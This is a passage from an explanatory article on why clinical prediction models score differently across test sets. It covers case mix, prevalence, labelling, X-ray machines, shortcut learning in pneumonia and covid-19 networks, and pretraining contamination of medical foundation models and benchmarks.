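| Average across held-out countries | 0.821 | 0.782 |

The boosted trees scored 0.053 lower in a new country than on the single split, but 0.036 lower than their average across the 30 splits. About a third of the apparent drop was therefore due to a lucky split, even though the researchers had fixed it in advance and had not searched for a good one.

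The scores varied by chance because the test set was small, with 205 people, 93 of whom had cancer. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.027 for a test set of that size, which matches the standard deviation across the 30 splits. Nearly all the splits gave an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.90. With an unlucky random seed, the models would have appeared to do slightly better in new countries than in familiar ones.

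The remaining 0.036 is uncertain too. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the ten countries, 95% of the averages fell between 0.773 and 0.877, a range that includes the random-split average of 0.857. They did not test the difference for statistical significance. The score for Japan was only 0.697, and a small sample can't explain it, because the largest study, with 547 people, was Japanese. But holding out a country always changes the training set as well as the test set, and holding out Japan removed more than a quarter of the data the model could have learned from.

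The AUROC also compares different pairs of patients in each design. In a random test set, many pairs combine a person with cancer from one study with a healthy person from another. One study contributed only healthy people (74), and another only people with cancer (11). A model that identifies the study can rank such pairs correctly without detecting cancer. When researchers hold out a whole study, both people in every pair come from that study, so identifying it doesn't help. The AUROC can't be calculated for the two studies that had only one group, so the average covers only 13 of the 15 studies.

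Zhang and colleagues showed that gut bacteria can be used to identify which study and country a sample came from, but they didn't test whether the cancer models used this information. Both one-sided studies are Indian, which also makes the score for India hard to interpret. It mostly compares healthy people in one study with cancer patients in the other, so differences in how the studies processed their samples could raise or lower it.

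The choice of split also affects how models compare. The boosted trees led the elastic net by 0.009 on the single random split and by 0.039 across countries. A team that used only the random split might reasonably have chosen the elastic net because it is simpler, and then seen a larger drop in score when using it in another country.

Other teams have found both smaller and larger differences between designs. *Saga* (2026) reports a model that predicts whether a patient's cancer will progress within a year. Its AUROC was 0.871 in a later period, 0.856 in other places and an average of 0.849 when each centre was held out in turn. The difference was much larger in *Real-world chronic recordings from implantable adaptive deep brain stimulation systems* (2026), which compared a random split of recordings from Parkinson's patients with a design that held out one day at a time. The score, which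 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 93.1% with the random split and 39.2% with held-out days. The researchers attribute this gap to leakage, so it is a poor guide to how much performance a properly tested model would lose.

### Surveys of published models

Reviewers have also collected papers that report both an internal and an external score for the same model. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers the largest set, 86 algorithms for reading medical images. Of these, 70 (81%) scored lower on external data. The score fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, including 21 where it fell by at least 0.10.

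Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that about 47% of the algorithms' scores changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, and fewer than 5% improved by 0.05 or more. The external datasets were usually much smaller than the development datasets, so many individual changes are measured imprecisely. But chance alone would make large rises about as common as large falls, and large falls were roughly ten times as common.

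Some of the rises may be misleading because the external images were easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes the reviewers as saying that an external set of breast ultrasound images contained "very straightforward examples".

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 papers on deep learning in radiology and could compare internal and external results in 77. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. The loss was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 papers and larger in the other 22%, close to the 24% in Yu and colleagues' review. The two reviews cover overlapping years of the same literature and probably share some papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent reviews. Kelly and colleagues also combined different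 measures, including accuracy, AUROC and how well a network outlines an organ, and a 6% loss doesn't mean the same thing on each.

Scores fall by a similar amount for older kinds of model. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* found that 32 of 127 new models had been tested externally. The median change in AUROC was −0.05. For intensive-care patients, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

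In Pinto Neto and Pinho's Parkinson's review, eight of ten models did worse on outside data. Among the six models scored by accuracy, the change ranged from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. One voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from another collection. The reviewers chose not to calculate an average loss because they considered ten comparisons too few and the researchers who had published both scores were a self-selected group.

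### Why the averages mislead

These averages leave out most models. Kelly and colleagues could compare scores in only 14% of their papers, and Pinto Neto and Pinho in 4%. Researchers who run an external test may have better data or more confidence in their model than those who don't, and some who get a bad result may not publish it. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many published scores were high, both internally and externally.

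Selective publication can make the average loss look smaller than it is. Suppose the loss in AUROC at a new hospital follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and researchers never publish a loss above 0.10. About 16% of the results then go unpublished, and the average published loss is only 0.036.

Selection can also make performance appear to drop when it hasn't. Suppose many models have a true AUROC of 0.80 at both the old hospital and the new one, but researchers publish a model only if its internal test score is above 0.80. If the internal test has a standard error of 0.04, the published internal scores average 0.83. An unselected external test then gives 0.80 on average, an apparent drop of 0.03. Both kinds of selection probably affect the real literature, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

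A more basic problem is that some reviews compare internal scores from one group of models with external scores from another. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 29 studies of lupus, an autoimmune disease. The 20 studies with only internal tests had a pooled sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 94%, compared with 90% and 92% for the nine with external tests.

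Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as significantly different, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Even a clear difference would not measure the effect of the test set, because the groups contain different models, tasks and patients. Their prediction interval is more informative, with sensitivity ranging from 32% to 99% for a new study with an external test.

This kind of comparison can even suggest that models perform better on external data. In *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025), the pooled AUROC was 0.83 for internal tests and 0.87 for external ones. Removing one small study lowered the internal figure to 0.78, which widened the apparent improvement from 0.04 to 0.09. Only 6 of the 30 studies ran both kinds of test.

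However, a real rise can occur within one study. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review on an eye cancer, lists three models with both scores. The AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 for one model and from 0.849 to 0.861 for another, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 for the third. The reviewers suggest that the largest rise may reflect differences between the two groups of patients. The second model also had poor calibration in the outside patients, which its higher AUROC did not reflect.

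Even an unbiased average would be a poor correction for a single model. Subtracting 0.05 from the internal score of every algorithm in Yu and colleagues' review would underestimate the external scores of half of them and overestimate those of the quarter that lost 0.10 or more. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that predicted which algorithms would lose that much.

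## Why does the same model score differently on different test sets?

A hospital that measures a lower score than the developers published needs to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If the model ranks patients well but predicts risks that are too high, adjusting one number may be enough. If it relies on some feature of the developers' X-ray machines, the hospital may need a different model.

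Chance can always make scores differ, especially when few test patients have the outcome. Optimism can explain a drop only if the original score was measured on patients whose data influenced the model. The other causes can change a finished model's score even when both test sets are large and free of leakage.

| Cause | Usual effect on AUROC | Usual effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Higher or lower | Better or worse |
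| Optimism in the original score | Lower | Predictions too extreme |
| Patients whose risks are more alike | Lower | None, if the model is correct |
| Rarer disease that looks the same | None | Predicted risks too high |
| Different measurement or labelling | Higher or lower | Often worse |
| Better treatment | Little change, or lower | Predicted risks too high |
| Shortcut that fails at new sites | Lower | Often worse |

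### How a correct model can get a lower AUROC

Suppose the trauma model's predictions are exactly right at two hospitals. The first treats everything from minor cuts to massive bleeding, while the second treats mostly moderate injuries because ambulances take the mildest and most severe cases elsewhere. Patients at the second hospital have more similar risks, so they are harder to rank.

A logistic regression adds up a patient's weighted predictors to get the *linear predictor*, which is the logarithm of the odds of death. If death is rare and the linear predictor follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the AUROC can be worked out in four steps:

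1. Nearly everyone survives, so the survivors' linear predictors follow almost the same curve as everyone's.
2. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The curve for patients who die therefore has the same width, but its centre is s² higher.
3. The difference between a random patient who died and a random survivor averages s², with a standard deviation of s√2.
4. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero.

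This gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If s is 1.2 at the first hospital, the AUROC is Φ(0.85), or 0.80. If s is 0.8 at the second, it is Φ(0.57), or 0.71. The model is equally right at both.

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives the same formula by assuming bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the outcome. In its simulations, the formula was very accurate for AUROCs up to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.90. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse to estimate the spread of patients' risks from published AUROCs.

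The effect also appears in real patients. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) used age, movement and pupil reaction to predict death within six months in patients with brain injuries. They built the model on one trial and tested it on 14 other datasets. In the development trial, s was 0.80 and the AUROC was 0.71, as the formula predicts.

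For each test dataset, they also calculated a *model-based AUROC*. They took the model's predicted risks, used them to simulate who would die, and measured the AUROC on the simulated deaths. The result is the score the model would get if its predictions were exactly right for those patients. Four of the datasets show how differently this can turn out:

| Dataset | s | AUROC if the model were correct | Measured AUROC |
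|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| PHARMOS | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| HIT I | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| APOE | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.68, but a perfectly correct model would have scored only 0.69, so case mix explains most of the fall. In PHARMOS, case mix explains little of the fall. The HIT I result is the most misleading, because the AUROC of 0.72 looks as good as the original score, but the patients were much more varied and a correct model should have reached 0.77. In APOE, the predictors were more strongly related to death than in the development trial.

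A single test for any change in AUROC can't show whether the model's weights are wrong or only the case mix differs. Nieboer and colleagues simulated one such test, which is meant to detect when a model won't transfer. It flagged a problem in 18% to 39% of samples where the model's weights were correct and only the case mix differed. It flagged a problem in only 1% to 3% of samples where the weights were wrong but more varied patients kept the AUROC at 0.92.

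### When the outcome is rarer

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 80 | 8 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 8/107 = 7.5% |

As with the extra survivors in the trauma example, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but any score that uses the positive predictive value (PPV) falls. The *F1 score*, common in machine learning, is 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity). Here it drops from 0.59 to 0.14.

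*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested networks across public X-ray collections. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell much more sharply on outside data than AUROC did. Both depend on positive predictive value, which changes with how common a finding is, so differences in frequency could account for part of the gap. They can't account for all of it, because specificity typically fell while sensitivity stayed high, and a change in frequency alone would affect neither.

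A rarer disease also worsens calibration, because the model then overestimates risk. If it correctly gives people with a positive result a 47% risk in the first clinic, it should give them 7.5% in the second. The odds of disease before the test have fallen from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, so everyone's predicted odds must fall by the same factor. In a logistic regression, this can be done by subtracting 2.4, the natural logarithm of 11, from the intercept.

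A change of patients lowers the AUROC in the trauma example but disturbs calibration in this one. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) relates this difference to the direction of cause and effect between predictors and outcome. In prognosis, the predictors usually help cause the outcome. If hospitals have different mixes of ages and injuries, but patients with the same age and injury have the same risk, calibration holds and the AUROC changes. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the predictors, such as fever or a shadow on an X-ray. If hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the AUROC holds and calibration changes.

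Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's AUROC and calibration both stay the same across two groups of patients, the groups were probably too similar to test the model much. A diagnostic model has passed a harder test if its AUROC stays the same while its calibration changes.

He checked the theory on 1,170 external tests of 342 heart disease models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and he had no calibration data to check the other half of the prediction. Many diagnostic models also use causes of disease, such as age. Reviews have found that sensitivity and specificity do vary with how common a disease is, possibly because patients in specialist hospitals tend to have more advanced disease.

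### Labels, machines and treatment

Errors in the labels lower the score of even a perfect model. Suppose a network has a true AUROC of 0.90, but a fifth of the images labelled as showing a disease don't show it. The network ranks those mislabelled images no higher than other healthy ones, so they contribute 0.5 instead of 0.90. The measured AUROC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. If the next hospital has correct labels, the score will rise to 0.90 even though the network hasn't changed.

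In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. One network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 on NIH images to 0.893 on images from two hospitals in Hanoi, which were labelled by agreement among five radiologists. Better labels may explain the rise, but the Hanoi images were also more uniform because they were all taken from behind, the standard view.

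At Stanford, the same network's average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824, on the findings the two collections shared. The threshold for flagging a finding transferred much worse. For fluid in the lungs, sensitivity dropped from 42% to under 1%, with the network flagging only one of the 121 affected images. Its AUROC for that finding was still above 0.82, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the drop.

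Changing the X-ray machine can lower a model's score more than changing the hospital. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a network to detect covid-19 on images from one model of X-ray machine at one Spanish hospital. At a second hospital, the AUROC was 0.098 lower on images from the same model of machine, 0.189 lower on images from another manufacturer's machine, and 0.335 lower on images from a third manufacturer's, where the network did no better than chance.

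The researchers attribute the last drop to the detector's response to radiation, which was linear in the third machine and logarithmic in the others. But only one machine had a linear response, so they couldn't separate the effect of that response from the effects of the machine's other differences. Each test set also had only 94 images.

In a study of dental X-rays, the drop in score seems to come from differences between patients instead. Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis*, trained networks in Berlin to find inflammation at the roots of teeth. Sensitivity was 48% in Berlin but 22% in Lucknow, India. Adjusting the Berlin images to match the brightness and contrast of the Indian ones didn't help. Lucknow patients had far fewer fillings and crowns, and sensitivity among them was 32% in images with such dental work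 and 17% in images without it. Dental work therefore explains part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much with only 30 images in each group.

The way a hospital extracts its data can also change the score, as it did in the silent test at the University of Michigan.

Treatment can change a model's score by changing patients' outcomes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 trauma patients have a 50% risk of death and the other 800 have a 5% risk. A model that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.80. If a new treatment halves the death rate in both groups, the AUROC falls only slightly, to 0.78. If doctors give the treatment only to the high-risk group, the AUROC falls to 0.70, because the two groups' death rates are now closer together. In both cases, the model's original predictions are too high for the treated patients. If doctors use the model to choose whom to treat, successful treatment can therefore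 lower the model's score.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A model can take a shortcut by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, on X-rays as on tumour slides. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

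Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, and at Mount Sinai an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

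The researchers split the NIH and Mount Sinai data by patient and trained the same kind of network on each source and on both together. They kept all the Indiana images for testing.

| Training data | AUROC, same source | AUROC, other training hospital | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five outside scores were significantly lower than the score on the same source. The other two, the Indiana scores of the networks trained on a single source, were not significantly lower. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so those scores have confidence intervals about 0.16 wide, and the significance test could easily have missed a real drop of 0.05.

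The 0.931 looks impressive until one ranks the images without looking at them. Zech and colleagues gave every Mount Sinai image a higher risk than every NIH image, and this alone scored 0.861. The arithmetic is short. The joint test set had 8,388 Mount Sinai images, about 2,869 of them with pneumonia, and 22,062 NIH images, about 265 with pneumonia. The AUROC is based on four kinds of pair:

| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Share of pairs | Score from hospital alone |
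|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.5 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 |

The total is 0.731 + 0.185 × 0.5 + 0.067 × 0.5, or about 0.86.

The same table explains the jointly trained network's AUROC of 0.931. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. If it ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, its overall AUROC would be 0.731 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733, or 0.93. Most of its apparent advantage over the other networks therefore came from pairs of images that it could rank by hospital alone.

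This changes how to interpret the drop to 0.815 in Indiana. All the Indiana pairs come from one source, so the fair comparison is with the network's scores within each training hospital, 0.805 and 0.733. The network did at least as well in Indiana, and it also scored higher there than the networks trained on one source. Pooling the data may have improved the network while making its internal score far too high.

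### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts to test whether networks exploit such differences. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
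|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis. When prevalence was equal across hospitals, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. This is strong evidence that the imbalance inflated the internal scores. The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, which suggests that the model learned less about pneumonia when it could use the hospital as a shortcut, but this is less certain because the Indiana confidence intervals overlap heavily.

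A neural network trained to identify the source of an image was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most other parts of the image also indicated the source.

Shortcuts can exist within one hospital, too. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images with 100% accuracy, because the emergency department and the wards used different manufacturers' machines. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network tested on a random split of Mount Sinai's images would score higher if it recognised the machine.

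### Covid-19 X-rays

In the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, many researchers built training sets with covid-19 images from one source and non-covid images from another, so knowing an image's source was enough to determine its diagnosis. Some used pneumonia images of children aged one to five as the non-covid images, so a network could score well by recognising adult chests.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, trained a network to distinguish German covid-19 images from NIH images of other pneumonia. The AUROC was 1.00 on held-out images from the same two sources but 0.38 on images from other sources, which is worse than guessing. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the network tended to rate the pneumonia images as more likely to be covid-19 than the actual covid-19 images. This can happen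 if the network relied on brightness or processing and the new pneumonia images resembled the German ones in those respects.

They then used images of both kinds that came from the same Spanish region and were processed by the same team. The AUROC was 0.96 on held-out images from these sources and 0.63 on images from other sources. Matching the sources helped but didn't remove the problem. In both experiments they had also cropped the images to the lungs to remove letters and markers, and that didn't remove the problem either.

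Further training on 160 images from two of the new sources raised the network's accuracy on those sources. This is weak evidence that the training fixed the problem, because each diagnosis still came from its own source, and the network may have learned a new shortcut, recognizing the source instead of the disease.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can start by training a second model to guess which dataset each patient came from. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed this *membership model* in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* and tried it with a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. The diagnostic model was developed on patients from general practice.

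| Test patients | Membership AUROC | AUROC for clots | Patients with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | – | 0.79 | 22% |
| General practice, first study | 0.56 | 0.76 | 16% |
| General practice, second study | 0.71 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Hospital | 0.68 | 0.85 | 23% |

The first study mainly tested whether the result could be reproduced, because its patients were hard to distinguish from the development patients. The AUROC rose in the other two studies, where patients' predicted risks were more spread out. A membership model, which predicts which dataset a patient came from, needs individual records from both datasets and can only detect differences in recorded data. In the first study, the predicted risks were clearly too high even though the recorded predictors looked almost the same, so something unrecorded probably differed.

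*Reweighting* estimates what the score would be if the outside patients had the same case mix as the development patients. Suppose half the development patients have severe injuries, but only a fifth of the outside patients do. Each severely injured outside patient counts 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 times, and each of the others counts 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 times. With many predictors, a membership model supplies the weights. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues proposed standardising the AUROC this way in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the interpretation of predictive performance*, to separate the effect of case mix from the effect of errors in the model's predictor weights.

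If the reweighted score returns to its original level, case mix explains the drop. If it stays low, the relationship between predictors and outcome has probably changed, or staff measure something differently. This reasoning assumes that the dataset records every difference that matters and that the two groups of patients overlap enough. If the outside hospital has only three severely injured patients, for example, the result depends almost entirely on those three.

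The 2026 proposal by Azizmalayeri and colleagues adds a similarity score for each patient. They train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It is trained only on development patients, so it reconstructs unfamiliar patients badly, and the size of the error measures how unusual a patient is. Developers can give other hospitals the autoencoder to reuse without sharing any patient records.

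One study held out each of five Dutch heart hospitals in turn and predicted death within 30 days of a valve implantation. Reweighting reduced or removed the loss in performance at three hospitals, but a clear gap remained at a fourth. At every hospital, the prediction error was much larger for the patients least like those in the development data.

Part of that last result may be an artefact of measuring error by the Brier score, which will be worse for unusual patients if more of them die, even if the model is perfect. The method also assumes that a patient who is hard to reconstruct is unusual in a way that matters for the prediction, and it has no natural cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar patients.

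*Recalibration* helps identify the cause because different problems need different corrections. If changing the intercept alone fixes the predictions, the overall level of predicted risk was wrong. If the slope also needs changing, the predictions were too extreme or too close to the average. If neither is enough, individual predictors probably have different effects in the new patients. In Debray and colleagues' first study, a new intercept was enough, but the hospital patients also needed a new slope. Estimating these corrections requires enough local outcomes, and they hold only until the patients or their care change again.

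Changing the intercept or using a new positive slope can't improve the AUROC, because every patient keeps the same rank. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* reports that a model for predicting falls had an AUROC of 0.825 in the older people it was developed on, 0.777 in younger adults using mental health services and 0.696 in those with learning disabilities. It suggests that the last group may need new predictors. The AUROC could also be lower in that group because the patients' risks are more similar to one another, and a model-based AUROC would help to distinguish between these explanations.

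None of these methods reliably detects a shortcut in images, because the clue usually isn't among the recorded predictors. Many developers offer *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether predictions were more likely to be right when the map focused on the chest. Adding this information to the network's confidence never raised the AUROC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, predictions with chest-focused maps were wrong slightly more often at the training hospital and less often in Hanoi.

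Two better checks are to compare images only within each hospital and to equalise how common the disease is across hospitals. Both exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia data, but neither reveals a shortcut based on a clue found at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss the patients who need one. Researchers can check for this by testing the network on X-rays taken before treatment.

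## How can models pretrained on huge datasets be tested on unseen patients?

All the tests described so far require researchers to know which patients a model learned from. For many newer models, nobody outside the company that built them knows this. Developers pretrain foundation models, like those for tumour slides, on huge amounts of data, such as text from the web, millions of medical images or the records of a whole health system. Other researchers then adapt these models to a medical task or use them as they are. If the pretraining data included test material, the test is *contaminated*.

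Suppose the trauma centre downloads a network pretrained on public chest X-rays and adapts it to detect collapsed lungs, using one of the same public collections, split by patient. The split keeps test patients out of the centre's own development data, but the network already learned from all of them during pretraining. The harm depends on what the pretraining data contained. Some networks learn from images alone, while others also learn from the radiologists' reports, which often state the diagnosis.

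### Exam questions and published cases

Researchers often test language models on medical exam questions, which are widely available on the web. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models only the answer choices for 2,576 questions and asked them to write each missing question. Another language model judged whether each attempt matched the original. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%.

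On average, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct. If memory explained that whole gap, it would add only about 2 points to the best model's score (26.8% of 7.4). The true figure could be higher, since a model may have learned from questions it can't reconstruct, or lower, since distinctive answer choices can make a question easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Hiding the answer choices changed average accuracy much more, lowering it from 82.3% to 50.9%.

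*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated contamination at 25% for MedGemma-27B, a medical model, and 12% for Llama-3.3-70B, a general one. On 200 uncontaminated questions, both models gave noticeably fewer correct answers, but their reasoning scores barely changed.

Published articles and case reports may also be in the pretraining data, but a model can't necessarily reproduce them. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* asked eight language models to complete the abstracts of biomedical papers. The completions were no more similar to the originals for papers published before a model's training cutoff than for papers published after it.

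### Public hospital datasets

Some public hospital data can be downloaded only after signing an agreement, which should keep out software that collects images from the web but not developers who sign. *CheXGenBench* (2025) argues that this requirement makes it very unlikely that general image generators have learned from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston chest X-ray database. However, according to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), the published descriptions of three medical models name MIMIC-CXR as pretraining data, and two of them also name three other large X-ray collections. Only one of the chest X-ray collections in that study was released after all the models being compared.

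When developers don't disclose their training data, researchers must look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the test data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four detection methods on public sets of clinical images with questions. One method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled order, as it should if it learned from the published file. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five models showed this pattern, while BLIP-2, an older non-medical model, did not.

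Two other methods, which look for questions that are unusually easy for a model, flagged BLIP-2 as strongly as the medical models. BLIP-2 could hardly have learned from the same medical questions, so these methods were unreliable. The fourth method searched 1.85 million published figures for near-matches to the test images. It flagged 19.8% of the images in one test set, or 4.2% with a stricter image comparison. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter comparison and found that each image and its match showed the same view of different patients, with one possible exception. These near-matches had no detectable effect on the probability that the models assigned to correct answers.

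### Archives used for both training and testing

Contamination is easiest to measure when an archive gives each patient a code. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) matched patient codes in TCGA, the public archive of tumour slides. One popular training set contained between 83.1% and 100% of the patients in each of four test sets. The lowest overlap, 83.1%, was with the test set that the training set's own creators had supplied alongside it.

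They then ran one published model on a test set that included both patients from its training data and new patients. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points higher for the training patients in all four groups of questions they compared. This result is imprecise. The largest gap, 71.8% against 64.3%, depends on only 14 questions about new patients. The model answered nine of them correctly, and one more correct answer would have almost closed the gap. The four groups also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

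These figures concern a later stage of training, in which the model learns to answer questions about slides. Grisi and colleagues examined the earlier stage, in which a network learns to represent the images. They used their score that compares how strongly a network's output reflects the diagnosis with how strongly it reflects the hospital. For Midnight-12k, which was pretrained only on TCGA, the odds form of this score was 2.5 times as high on TCGA images as on others. But every network scored higher on the TCGA images, by a median factor of 1.36 for networks with TCGA in their pretraining data and 1.26 for the rest. Midnight-12k also ranked first on the non-TCGA images, so contamination accounts for only part of its lead.

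### Testing on newer material

A common solution is to test a model on material from after its *training cut-off*, the date when its training data end, because the model can't have learned from something that didn't yet exist. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities where verified doctors answer questions, and grades a language model's answer against the points in the doctor's reply. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cut-off than on the full set.

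A drop in score on new cases suggests contamination, but it can have other causes. Medicine changes, so a model can do worse on new cases even if it never memorised an old one. If a guideline replaces the recommended drug in 2025, a model trained on data up to 2024 will give the old answer in 2026. The new cases may also be harder, which would lower most models' scores at once.

Yan and colleagues tested the role of missing knowledge by letting six models use retrieved medical literature on cases from January 2026. Four of them show how much the results varied:

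| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

With the literature, Qwen3-14B recovered the whole loss, but GPT-5.2 recovered only about a seventh of it. This suggests that missing knowledge matters, at least for some models. The result doesn't separate the two effects, because the literature might also have raised scores on the older cases, and the researchers didn't report that comparison.

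Old cases that a hospital never published could help separate the effect of contamination from the effect of changes in medicine. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 70% of old published cases right, 66% of old private cases and 60% of new private cases. If the three sets are equally difficult, contamination accounts for 4 points of the drop and changes in medicine for 6. A hospital considering the model needs the 60% figure to judge how it would perform, because its next patients will be new and treated under current guidelines. Updating the model or giving it current literature may recover the 6 points, but not the other 4, which came from the model's exposure to the published cases during training.

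A date-based test is impossible when all the cases were published before the models' training cut-offs. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* took its 67 cases from books published between 2020 and 2023, before the cut-offs of all the models tested on them. In other tests, the scores are too high to be informative. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared results across 24 exam sittings, and the three strongest models got at least 96.5% right in every one. These results show no sign of contamination, but they leave little room for a difference between sittings to appear.

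### Private data, early splits and new cases

A hospital's private records of real patients are unlikely to be in a model's pretraining data unless the hospital has shared them with a developer. But other researchers can't check the results of tests on private records, and Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that protected patient data generally can't leave a hospital's control. This makes it easier for a hospital to test models that run on its own computers than models that run on a company's. For shared tests, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers upload their models to an isolated server that holds the test data, with a limit on how often they can submit.

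Researchers who do their own pretraining can split the data before they start. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) assigned UK Biobank participants to training, tuning and test sets and kept those sets through pretraining and every later step. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) also kept its 51,775 test images out of pretraining. The test data are sure to stay unseen only for models that follow the same split. If another team pretrains on UK Biobank with a different split, its training data will include many of the first team's test participants.

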